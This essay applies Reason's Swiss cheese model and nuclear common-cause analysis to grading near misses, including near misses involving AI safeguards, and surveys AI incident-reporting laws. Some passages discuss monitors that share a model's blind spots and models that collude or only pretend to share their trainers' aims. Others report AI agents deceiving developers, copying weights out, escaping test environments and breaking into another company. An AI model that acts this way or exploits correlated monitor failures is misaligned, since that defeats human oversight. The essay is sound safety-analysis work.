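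Reason's Swiss cheese model explains how a well-protected system can run for years with many faults and then have an accident. It also explains why dismissing the person who made the last mistake may leave most of the danger in place. Each slice is a barrier, and in a near miss the hazard has passed through some slices and stopped at another. But Reason gives no sizes for the holes and no probability that they will line up. If two hazards each pass through three slices and stop at the fourth, the events look the same in his diagram, even if the fourth slice stops 99 per cent of hazards in one case and half in the other.

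An earlier version of the Swiss cheese model, in Reason's 1997 book, reduced every accident to hazards, defences and losses. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, explain that he drew all the defences alike because it is often hard to separate the parts of a system that protect it from the parts that do its work, and a pilot, for example, does both. An AI developer has the same difficulty when it relies on a model both to do a task and to refuse dangerous parts of it.

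### What the critics object to

Several researchers have complained that the Swiss cheese model gives investigators no way to match its slices and holes to a real event. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) tested health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model on an unlabelled version of its diagram. Larouzee and Le Coze report that most knew a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure. But only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes, and about half thought the arrow through the holes led to an error instead of an accident.

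Reason accepted much of this criticism. He had written in 1990 that the terms of his theory were "still unacceptably vague", and that it would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. In a 2006 review that he co-wrote for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, he conceded that no experiment could refute the Swiss-cheese model, but replied that it "was never intended to be a scientific model on that level". This is a fair defence of a picture that helps people talk about accidents, but anyone who wants to grade near misses with it still has to define each barrier and decide what counts as its failure.

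Erik Hollnagel and Nancy Leveson, two safety researchers, raised the more basic objection that Reason's model treats an accident as a sequence of failures, when accidents can also arise from interactions between parts that are each working as intended. For example, a helicopter and a jet near Reagan National could pass dangerously close with neither off course, and an assessor who looked only for failed barriers might find none.

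Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason's model by replying that its critics consider only the 2000 drawing. A 1995 version had arrows running both ways between the levels of an organisation, and separate paths for human error and barrier failure. This shows that Reason's thinking was less simple than his critics suggest, but their criticism still applies to the drawing that most people use, and to a grading scheme that lists barriers in a fixed order.

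Sidney Dekker, another critic, argues that organisations can drift towards danger through many small adjustments, so a picture of fixed layers soon goes out of date. Reason had described something similar. He observed in his 1990 paper that spending on production brings quick and fairly certain results, while the results of spending on safety are uncertain and hard to see, so managers tend to favour production when the two conflict. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, added that safeguards can wear away during years without accidents, because nothing happens to make people worry about them.

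One of his examples comes from the Royal Navy. Between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, Britain was at peace with the other major powers, and a captain's promotion depended largely on how brightly his ship shone. Crews took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and filed and polished them until they no longer kept water out. An inspector counting barriers would still have counted every door.

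Leveson also objected that the Swiss-cheese model assumes the barriers are independent and their holes line up by chance. Some supporters do describe it that way, including Perneger, who wrote that the holes open and close at random. But in 1998 Reason argued that an organisation's culture can affect every barrier at once. If managers don't take a hazard seriously, they may skimp on training, put up with poor equipment and leave known faults unrepaired, which weakens several barriers together. He thought only culture was widespread enough to do this in a well-defended system, but a bad batch of fuel can also stop every diesel generator at a plant, however good its culture is.

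### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose three barriers each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all three fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 1,000 times. Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. That cause strikes once in every 100 times, and each barrier also fails separately nine times in 100:

P(all three fail) = 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

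All three now fail together about one time in 93, nearly 11 times as often as before. Each barrier still fails one time in ten, so testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the increase.

Adding more barriers that share the same weakness hardly helps.

| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
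| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

The shared cause occurs 1 time in 100, so no number of extra barriers can make an accident rarer than that. Improving the barriers separately doesn't help much either. Halving the rate at which each of the three barriers fails separately would lower the chance of losing all three only from 1 in 93 to 1 in 99, while halving the rate of the shared cause would lower it to 1 in 175.

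Even a weak link between barriers matters. If only a hundredth of each barrier's failures were shared, all three would fail together about once in 508 times, twice as often as if they were independent. Some shared causes defeat only some of the barriers. If a tenth of failures are shared, and half of those affect all three barriers while half affect only two, a formula in the NRC's handbook gives a probability of about 1 in 156 that all three fail.

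A link between barriers can also change the score of a single event. In the invented loss of power at a nuclear plant, the second diesel generator's 0.03 chance of failing gave a CCDP of 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the first failure is a sign of a problem that raises the second generator's chance of failing to 0.15, the CCDP becomes:

0.15 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.5 × 10⁻³

The score is five times as high, and the event changes from an important precursor to a significant one.

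The NRC's average figures imply a weaker link than this. Its handbook gives an example with three generators, each with a chance of about 0.027 of failing while running. About 1.1 per cent of failure events involve two of the generators, and 0.35 per cent involve all three. If one generator fails, the chance that a particular other one will fail rises only to about 0.035. The chance that both of the others will fail rises by a much larger factor, from about 0.0007 if the generators are independent to about 0.0046.

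Those averages cover every kind of failure, including some that reveal nothing about the other generators. A figure as high as 0.15 could be right if contaminated fuel caused the first generator to fail and the same tank supplied the second. The NRC has estimated separate figures for different kinds of cause, but it generally advises analysts not to use them for the main score. Its failure records don't sort causes in a way that matches the mistakes plants make, and a rare cause that strongly links generators would get too low a figure.

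After one generator fails, a plant may test the other, find that it works and argue that the two had no problem in common. Under its Failure Memory Approach, the NRC doesn't lower the score for this. Even when a shared cause is a real possibility, the second generator will usually pass its test. But some checks provide more evidence than a successful start. If the first generator failed because of bad fuel, and a sample from the second generator's separate tank was clean, the analyst would have good reason to think the two did not share that fault. The handbook allows exceptions when redundant equipment could not have shared the cause, but these are expected to be extremely rare.

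### Which barriers count as independent?

The NRC's analysts identify barriers that might fail together by looking for similarities in design or manufacturer, maintenance, environment and service conditions. Using different kinds of equipment removes only some of these similarities. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed on both electric and turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps. The pumps had different power sources so that one fault would not stop them all, but they had similar parts.

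Physical separation seems to reduce common-cause failures. In a preliminary review of 341 such failures recorded between 1989 and 2021, the NRC found that only about 10 per cent involved similar equipment at different reactors. Until it has better estimates, it tells analysts to multiply the usual common-cause figures by 0.1 when the equipment belongs to different reactors at one site.

The NRC's models still leave out many possible links between failures. They generally consider common-cause failures only among duplicate parts of the same system, because that is how the NRC's contractor records the data. If two different safety systems use the same make of valve, the models treat failures of those valves as independent. The handbook says this can understate the risk.

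Chemical companies often deal with the problem by not counting doubtful layers. In a method called layer of protection analysis, a safeguard counts as an independent layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself and the company can check, through tests and records, that it works. It also must not depend on whatever started the sequence or on any other layer already counted.

If a level sensor sticks and a tank begins to overfill, an alarm that uses the same sensor does not count as a barrier, because the same fault disabled it. A switch that stops the pump when the liquid gets too high can count if it has its own sensor and staff test it regularly. If that switch and an alarm with a third sensor both send their signals through the same controller, the analyst would normally count only one of them.

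The NRC's approach gives partial credit for partly independent barriers, but it needs decades of failure records to estimate how strongly the barriers are linked. The chemical industry's rule gives no extra credit for a safeguard that shares a part with another, even though that safeguard may still add some protection. This rule is safer when nobody knows how often two safeguards fail together.

### When one AI model fills several roles

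An AI developer may use one copy of a model to do a task, a second to watch for dangerous actions and a third to grade the result. A simple count would give at least two safeguards, the second and third copies. But all three copies have the same training, so if the first does not recognise that an action is dangerous, the other two may not either. The NRC's four kinds of similarity all have counterparts in AI systems.

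| What the barriers share | Example with generators | Example with AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The same faulty part | The same model, or similar training data |
| Maintenance | The same wrong setting | The same flawed update |
| Environment | A flood that reaches both | A misleading document that both models read |
| Service conditions | A load too heavy for both | A task too long for both to follow |

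A flawed update could be particularly serious if a developer uses the same model to do the work and to monitor it, because one training mistake could weaken both the worker and the monitor. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make them behave badly in many unrelated areas.

Adding a person does not always add a layer. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous action in ten, and a human reviewer wrongly approves one in ten of those the reviewer sees. If the reviewer checks every action independently, only one dangerous action in 100 gets past both. But if the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags, an action gets through whenever the monitor misses it or the reviewer approves it:

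0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Nearly one in five dangerous actions now gets through. The monitor and the reviewer form a single layer, like the two alarms in the INES example that relied on the same worker. That layer stops an action only if the monitor and the reviewer both work.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses among seven AI safety techniques by asking whether each might fail under each of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a model that pretends to share its trainers' aims. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods had nearly the same weaknesses: training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Training on people's ratings could fail under five of the conditions. The other two could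 fail under the same five and also if AI systems colluded with each other.

Other techniques shared fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be safe. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, and may work even if nobody can judge the model's answers reliably. In Dung and Mai's table, the only weakness the two clearly share is that a model may behave well in training and dangerously in new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although they don't know whether debate works in practice.

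Their results come from argument rather than experiments, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. Their table and text are sometimes inconsistent. For example, in the table they mark iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they warn that it may be prone to both. They considered only methods used to train or design a model. They left out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm an unsafe model can do, which would make up many of the barriers in an AI near miss.

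Two techniques that share a weakness can still fail separately. Suppose a dangerous condition exists 20 per cent of the time, and each technique has a 50 per cent chance of failing when the condition exists and never fails otherwise. Each technique then fails 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent while the condition lasts, both fail at once 5 per cent of the time. That is five times the 1 per cent expected if they shared no weakness, but half the 10 per cent expected if they always failed together.

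### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem, because their mistakes can be closely linked too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78.

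The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from research published in 2014, not from people answering the same questions. Some of the correlation also comes from the events themselves, because most sensible forecasters will give a surprising event too low a probability and so err in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

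*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when small models made rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors, across 105 pairs, was 0.83, or between 0.64 and 0.67 with methods that reduce the effect of extreme values. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike in their errors than models from different families. If this also held for monitoring, choosing a monitor from another company would give less protection than it seems to.

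The same research suggests why asking one model several times is a poor substitute for an independent check. A model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around their average, so combining them would cancel much of the random variation. But the average could still be wrong, and more answers from the same model would not correct that error.

Neither set of results measures how well models detect dangerous actions, or includes the strongest models of late 2026. Error correlations also can't be converted directly into the chance that two monitors will miss the same action. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer to a hard science question, out of the cases where at least one of them is wrong.

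For monitors, the equivalent would be to show both the same dangerous actions and count the ones that both miss. Suppose each monitor misses 10 actions out of 100. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss the same action only once. If they miss eight of the same actions, the second monitor catches only two of the ten that the first one missed.

This matters most when an analyst grades a near miss in which one monitor has already failed. If only the second monitor could still have prevented the accident, treating the two as independent would put the probability of an accident at 0.1, when with the overlap in this example it would be 0.8. Under the chemical industry's rule, the analyst would not count the second monitor as a separate layer until someone had measured the two monitors' overlap.

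## How can a safeguard that worked be told from luck?

To tell a safeguard that worked from luck, an analyst has to look at how the event ended and what would have come next. The methods used in nuclear power and aviation suggest four questions to ask about any event that ended without harm:

1. Did the event call on the safeguard, or stop before reaching it?
2. Did the safeguard end the event, or did something unplanned end it?
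3. Would the safeguard still have worked if the timing, the target or the people on duty had been slightly different?
4. How many independent barriers remained?

A safeguard clearly worked during the fire at the Waterford nuclear plant in March 2024, when a diesel generator took over powering one of the plant's two sets of safety equipment.

Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes a clear lucky escape. Her students analysed an airline's maintenance data and found that rare maintenance errors sometimes caused flaps and slats on the front edge of the wing to drop on one side during flight. These movable surfaces give a wing more lift at low speed. The fault had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical moment.

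In the third case, the prescribed distance between aircraft failed as a safeguard, but the pilots' skill saved them. Tamuz reports that the pilots almost lost control while following Boeing 757s, which leave tornado-like spirals of air behind them. Analysts at NASA's reporting scheme noticed the pattern, but their data didn't reach the right officials at the FAA. Nobody corrected the problem until wake turbulence had contributed to several accidents.

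### Did the safeguard act?

An event is evidence about a safeguard only if it tested that safeguard. The loss of power at Waterford tested the generator. The plant's emergency pumps never had to inject water, so the event is no evidence that they would have kept the core cool. The two aviation events tested the planned safeguards, which were the maintenance procedure and the prescribed distance, and both failed.

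The UK Airprox Board assesses close encounters between aircraft. According to its *Airprox barrier assessment*, in 2016 its members used one black label for any barrier that they couldn't assess or that didn't apply. From 2017 they separated barriers that were "not present" from those that were present but "not used". For example, a pilot could not have asked a controller for help if none was available, but if one was available and nobody called, the barrier existed and might help next time.

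A safeguard can end an event even when it is only partly in place. In the Board's example, only one of the two aircraft has a collision warning system, but its pilot uses the warning to avoid the other aircraft in good time. The Board rates that barrier as partly available and fully effective.

For the second question, the analyst can ask whether anything people or equipment did after the danger arose changed the outcome. The UK Airprox Board's *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019) gives its most serious grade, category A, to encounters in which "providence played a major part". The pilots either didn't know about the other aircraft or couldn't do anything in time to make a real difference. The United crew who narrowly missed a mountain near Dulles in 1974 would meet that description, because they learned of the danger only after landing.

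The Board's other grades separate luck from skill less well. Category B includes encounters in which chance reduced the safety margin and encounters in which a pilot took emergency action at the last minute. Category C includes both "fortuitous circumstances" and timely avoiding action. Readers therefore have to consult the full assessment to learn which safeguards worked.

The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012) classes an encounter as "critical" if chance prevented the collision. Critical encounters made up 118 of 568 reports in 1980 (21 per cent) and 14 of 138 in 2005 (10 per cent). Pilots may have changed which events they reported, so the lower share isn't proof that luck had come to matter less.

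### What if things had been slightly different?

Tamuz defines a near accident as an event that could have caused harm "under slightly different circumstances". An analyst has to decide which circumstances to change, and can reasonably choose those that already vary from day to day. Every flight includes a take-off and a landing, so it is plausible that a flap could have dropped during one of them.

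Suppose, with invented figures, that a flap is equally likely to drop at any moment in a two-hour flight, and that a drop would cause an accident only during ten of those minutes. One drop in 12 would cause an accident. Paté-Cornell's team made a similar calculation for take-off, landing and bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure as a result.

The answer is less certain for the wake turbulence. A less skilled pilot, or a skilled one in a lighter aircraft, might have lost control. At Waterford, the time of day or the shift on duty would probably have made little difference, because emergency generators start automatically.

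The fourth question is what would have happened if the stopping barrier had failed. Gnoni and Saleh judge an event more hazardous the further it advanced before something interrupted it. That is a useful guide, but an event that has passed three weak barriers may still have two strong ones ahead of it, while another may stop early with no barriers left. Waterford's other set of safety equipment still had outside power, whereas a pilot who lost control close to the ground would have had no other safeguard.

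These answers apply to each barrier separately, since a single event can include both a success and a failure. The Institute of Medicine's *Near-Miss Analysis* (2004) makes a similar point about hospitals, where near misses show both weaknesses and how people recover from them. In the wake turbulence events, the prescribed distance failed but the pilots' actions helped, so calling the events either a success or pure luck would leave out part of what happened.

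Some events stop because the source of the danger wasn't capable of going further. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) gives the example of malware that gets into an organisation's network but does no damage because the attacker configured it for the wrong software. This is a lucky escape, because no safeguard stopped the malware and a more competent attacker would have got further. It is also a lucky escape when an AI system attempts something dangerous and fails only because it lacks the skill.

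### How much does one success prove?

Seven months after the fire, one of Waterford's diesel generators failed a 24-hour test. The safeguard did work in March, but one success is weak evidence that it will work next time.

Suppose an analyst knows nothing about a safeguard and treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior, and *A Formal Framework for Knowledge Acquisition* uses it for the tosses of a coin that may be biased. The expected probability of failure on the next demand is then:

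(failures so far + 1) / (demands so far + 2)

Before any demands, this is 1/2. One success lowers it to 1/3.

| Successes, with no failures | Expected failure probability | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 26% |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 3% |
| 299 | 1 in 301 | 1% |

One success is weak evidence that a safeguard is good, because poor safeguards usually work too. A safeguard that fails once in ten demands works 90 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 100 works 99 per cent, so a single success hardly helps an analyst tell which kind it is. A failure is much more informative, because it is ten times as likely with the worse safeguard.

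It takes 299 demands without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 100 demands. If a safeguard fails on average once in 100 demands, the probability that it gets through *n* demands without failing is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 when *n* is 299. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to 473. For a failure rate below one in 1,000, the documentation for the software library *reliability* gives a figure of 2,995 tests without a failure.

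Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular side effect, the upper 95 per cent limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such results to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question matters for safeguards, because a monitor's silent failures will look like successes if nobody checks whether it has missed anything.

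Few safeguards face hundreds of real demands, so analysts need other evidence, such as tests and inspections. Paté-Cornell's work on the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles shows how much the choice of evidence matters. In 1990 she estimated that the tiles would cause an accident about once in 1,000 flights. Her evidence included tiles that technicians had found poorly bonded but that had not come off.

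NASA apparently thought she had overstated the danger, because several flights had since lost no tiles. It asked a contractor to redo the analysis, and the contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead. Only one had been lost in the first 68 flights, so the estimate fell to one in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it rose back to about one in 1,000. If two events can triple an estimate, it was based on too little evidence. The poorly bonded tiles were a better guide because technicians could find them before any flight had gone wrong.

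### When a harmless event raises the estimate

The wake turbulence is a worked example here, with invented figures. The first barrier is the prescribed distance, and the second is the pilots' ability to keep control. Suppose each has an expected failure probability of 0.1, based on evidence equivalent to one failure in ten past trials. The analyst then adds the new event to each record.

| | Before the event | In the event | After the event |
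|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed distance fails | 1/10 | Failed | 2/11 |
| Pilots lose control | 1/10 | Held | 1/11 |
| Both fail | 0.010 | No accident | 2/121, or about 0.017 |

Although nobody was hurt, the estimated chance of an accident on the next similar flight has risen by about 65 per cent, because the failure nearly doubled the first estimate while the success lowered the second by only 9 per cent. An analyst should therefore be more worried after this event, but people in the near-miss experiments tended to feel reassured.

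The event itself has a different grade, about a 1 in 10 chance of an accident, because only the pilots could prevent one after the distance had failed.

Multiplying the two estimates assumes the barriers fail independently. That may be wrong here, because wakes strong enough to make the prescribed distance unsafe may also be the hardest to recover from. The calculation also assumes the past trials resembled the event. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) notes that a safety system's failure probability is generally different in normal conditions and in an accident. For example, pilots who recover easily from ordinary turbulence may do much worse behind a 757.

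The table counts the pilots' recovery as a full success, even though they almost lost control. An analyst who thought that such a narrow recovery proved nothing would leave the second estimate at 1/10, and the chance that both fail would be 0.018. The result also holds only if nobody has changed either barrier since. If the FAA had increased the prescribed distance after the first reports, the old record would no longer apply.

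The result can reverse if the analyst also counts the flights on which nothing happened. Suppose the distance had been enough on eight other flights since the original ten trials. The estimated chance that the first barrier fails would be 2/19, and the chance that both fail would be 2/19 × 1/11, or 0.0096, slightly lower than at the start. An analyst who sees only reports of near misses will not know about those flights and may overestimate how often the distance fails.

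A long record for the first barrier can also reverse the result. If the distance had already failed ten times in 100 trials, one more failure would raise its estimated chance of failure only from 0.100 to 0.109. The pilots' success would slightly outweigh that increase, and the chance that both fail would drop to 0.0099. The same happens if the analyst already expected frequent failures. With a uniform prior for each barrier, the chance that both fail starts at 1/4, and the event lowers it to 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9.

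### Are these judgements too subjective?

The third question is what might have happened, and critics can object that the answer is only an opinion. Some aviation records do rest on opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety* (1987) explains that an American report of a near midair collision required only that a pilot or crew member believed there had been a near miss, whatever the distance between the aircraft. The UK Airprox Board also admits that its barrier weights are subjective. It used the views of a group of experienced pilots and controllers to give pilots' ability to see and avoid each other 5 per cent of the total weight in controlled airspace and 20 per cent in uncontrolled airspace.

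The Board tries to limit the problem by telling its members not to speculate about what would have happened if something else had also gone wrong. This is sensible, because almost any event looks serious if an assessor imagines enough further failures. But members still have to judge what might have happened. Category B includes emergency action that "averted a likely collision", and calling a collision likely requires a view of what would have happened without that action.

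Strict definitions have a drawback too, because even a clear one can leave out dangerous events. Tamuz describes a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York that controllers didn't report because it didn't fit the formal definition of an operational error.

The best reply to the objection is that an analyst can divide the judgement into smaller ones that others can check. An airline that thinks the flaps could have caused a crash can measure how much of a flight is spent taking off and landing, and count how often flaps drop. Where no data exist, the analyst can at least give a separate figure for each barrier. Both groups in the dispute over the Browns Ferry fire published their figures for each function, so a reader can see that they disagreed most about whether the plant could have injected water at high pressure, and can then look at the evidence about the pumps.

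This makes disagreements easier to find but doesn't settle them all. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations balance agreeing on what an event meant with interpreting it correctly. A group may discuss an event until everyone agrees and still be wrong, so assessors should each record a grade before they meet, then publish the range of grades.

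Sometimes there is too little evidence to assign any grade. The UK Airprox Board puts such cases in category D, which means that members could not determine the risk. The board doesn't always need this category. Its *Assessment Summary Sheet for UKAB Meeting on Wednesday 18th June 2025* (2025) lists 22 encounters, two of them in category A and none in D.

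## What do AI incident reports record today?

Most AI reporting laws apply only after serious harm, and few require a description of the safeguards involved. An analyst grading a harmless AI event may therefore have little more than a date and a short description. A more useful rule or database would cover events in which something averted the harm, and would record which safeguards failed, which held, and which the event never reached.

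*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of "AI incident" as of July 2025 and used a definition that included near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that regulations and databases differ on whether near misses count and whether harm must have happened.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information that was public by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent of them, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

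### Laws that start from harm

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A near miss normally leads to none of these, so the company doesn't have to report it.

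A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signatories promise a first report within two days if critical infrastructure has suffered serious disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They must also analyse the root cause, including any failures of safeguards that led to the model's harmful output, and report related patterns such as data on near misses. The code requires more than American state laws do, but signatories report near misses only as background to an event that already counts as serious, and they can leave out safeguards that held or that the event never reached.

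California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers "critical safety incidents". Most of its definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. One part of the definition requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Some near misses would qualify under that part, but many would not.

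The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lists only four things a report must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Suppose a model tries to copy its own weights, the files that hold what it has learned, to an outside server. In one case a network filter blocks the transfer, and in another the server happens to be full. If both events qualified, the reports could have the same date, legal reason and setting. The developer could explain the difference in the short statement but would not have to.

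Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor can see them, although companies may have removed anything they call a trade secret. The office must also send the legislature a yearly report, first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report will contain anonymised totals, so outsiders may be able to count incidents but will not be able to grade them.

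New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Its reports have the same four fields, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. They go through a secure portal to DIGIT, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers have 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident occurred, or learn facts that give them good reason to believe it did, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If death or serious injury is an imminent risk, they must also warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits.

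A short reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the event. Anthropic, for example, took about two months to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A report should therefore give the dates when the event happened, when the company found it and when the company reported it.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, contrasts how two of these laws applied to one event. Californian officials said that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, another AI company, did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that California needs to ensure the government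 gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Databases that include near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly wealthy countries on policy, distinguishes an AI *incident*, which leads to harm, from an AI *hazard*, which "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Hazards include near misses, but also dangerous flaws that nobody has yet triggered. In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for governments and others to adapt. Most of the criteria describe the harm, the people affected and the AI system, and none calls for a list of the barriers and the state of each.

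The OECD also runs a monitor that covers incidents and hazards. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the monitor generates labels for harm, severity, location and the groups involved. A severity label would be useful for comparing harms but would not show how close a harmless event came to causing harm.

The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation and aims to stop companies repeating each other's mistakes. Its editors group public reports about the same event into one record, which volunteers and researchers can label using optional schemes. One scheme separates harm that happened from harm that could have happened. Another links an event to known or possible technical causes and gives the evidence for each link. These labels can identify a near miss, but the database depends on public reports, so it has no record of an event that a safeguard stopped inside a company unless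 the company discloses it.

*The Agent Incident Registry* addresses part of this gap by requiring fields about how an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, came to fail. Its creators use disclosed incidents to design test scenarios. A developer could also use these scenarios to measure safeguards, by running the same one many times and counting how often each safeguard stops the failure.

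### A federal definition of a near miss

In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted visa applications on a live government website during testing. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the announcement did not specify how officials would check compliance or what penalties companies would face. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

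The most detailed American guidance followed on 16 October, when the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not this affects anyone outside. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

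These definitions use a different end state from the one in the state laws. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and does no damage, the federal agencies would call it an incident because control has failed. An analyst whose end state is serious harm to people or property would call the same event a near miss. In a federal near miss, the agent has not got past its controls. Counts of "near misses" from two schemes could therefore cover entirely different events, so a report should specify which end state it uses.

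The definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This makes sense for measuring how often agents misbehave on their own, but the same barriers may have to stop both kinds of event. If a payment limit stops an agent from sending money to the wrong account, the event is evidence about the limit, whether the agent misjudged its task or obeyed a hidden instruction. A database meant for grading safeguards should include both kinds of event and record the cause of each.

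The practices are voluntary, but they require more evidence than any of the state laws. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should keep model weights, network logs and rejected tool calls, which are the agent's blocked attempts to use a program or service. A rejected call is a direct record of a safeguard that worked. Before resuming work, developers should also check that their improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. They could use a similar replay to test a safeguard that the original event never reached.

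After meeting any legal duties, developers can share information about incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The practices also advise them to score the severity of both, but list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could score the same near miss differently.

| Rule or database | Does it cover averted harm? | What does it record about safeguards? | Recipient and deadline |
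|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Only as background to a serious incident | Failures that contributed, under the code | AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| California's SB 53 | Only some cases of deception by a model | Nothing specific | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No general duty | Nothing specific | DIGIT; 72 hours |
| OECD framework | Yes, as hazards | No list of barriers | None set |
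| AI Incident Database | Yes, if public reports exist | Optional notes on causes | The database; no deadline |
| Federal practices | Yes | Logs, rejected actions and causes | NIST and the NSA; voluntary |

### Borrowing from nuclear power and aviation

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed reporting duties that would start well before any harm, based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. If the developer then discovered an event that weakened a claim in the argument, it would have to report the event within 24 hours.

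For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert carry out a certain kind of cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the developer then found someone using the model to get coaching for such an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack had caused no damage. The agency that received the report could investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

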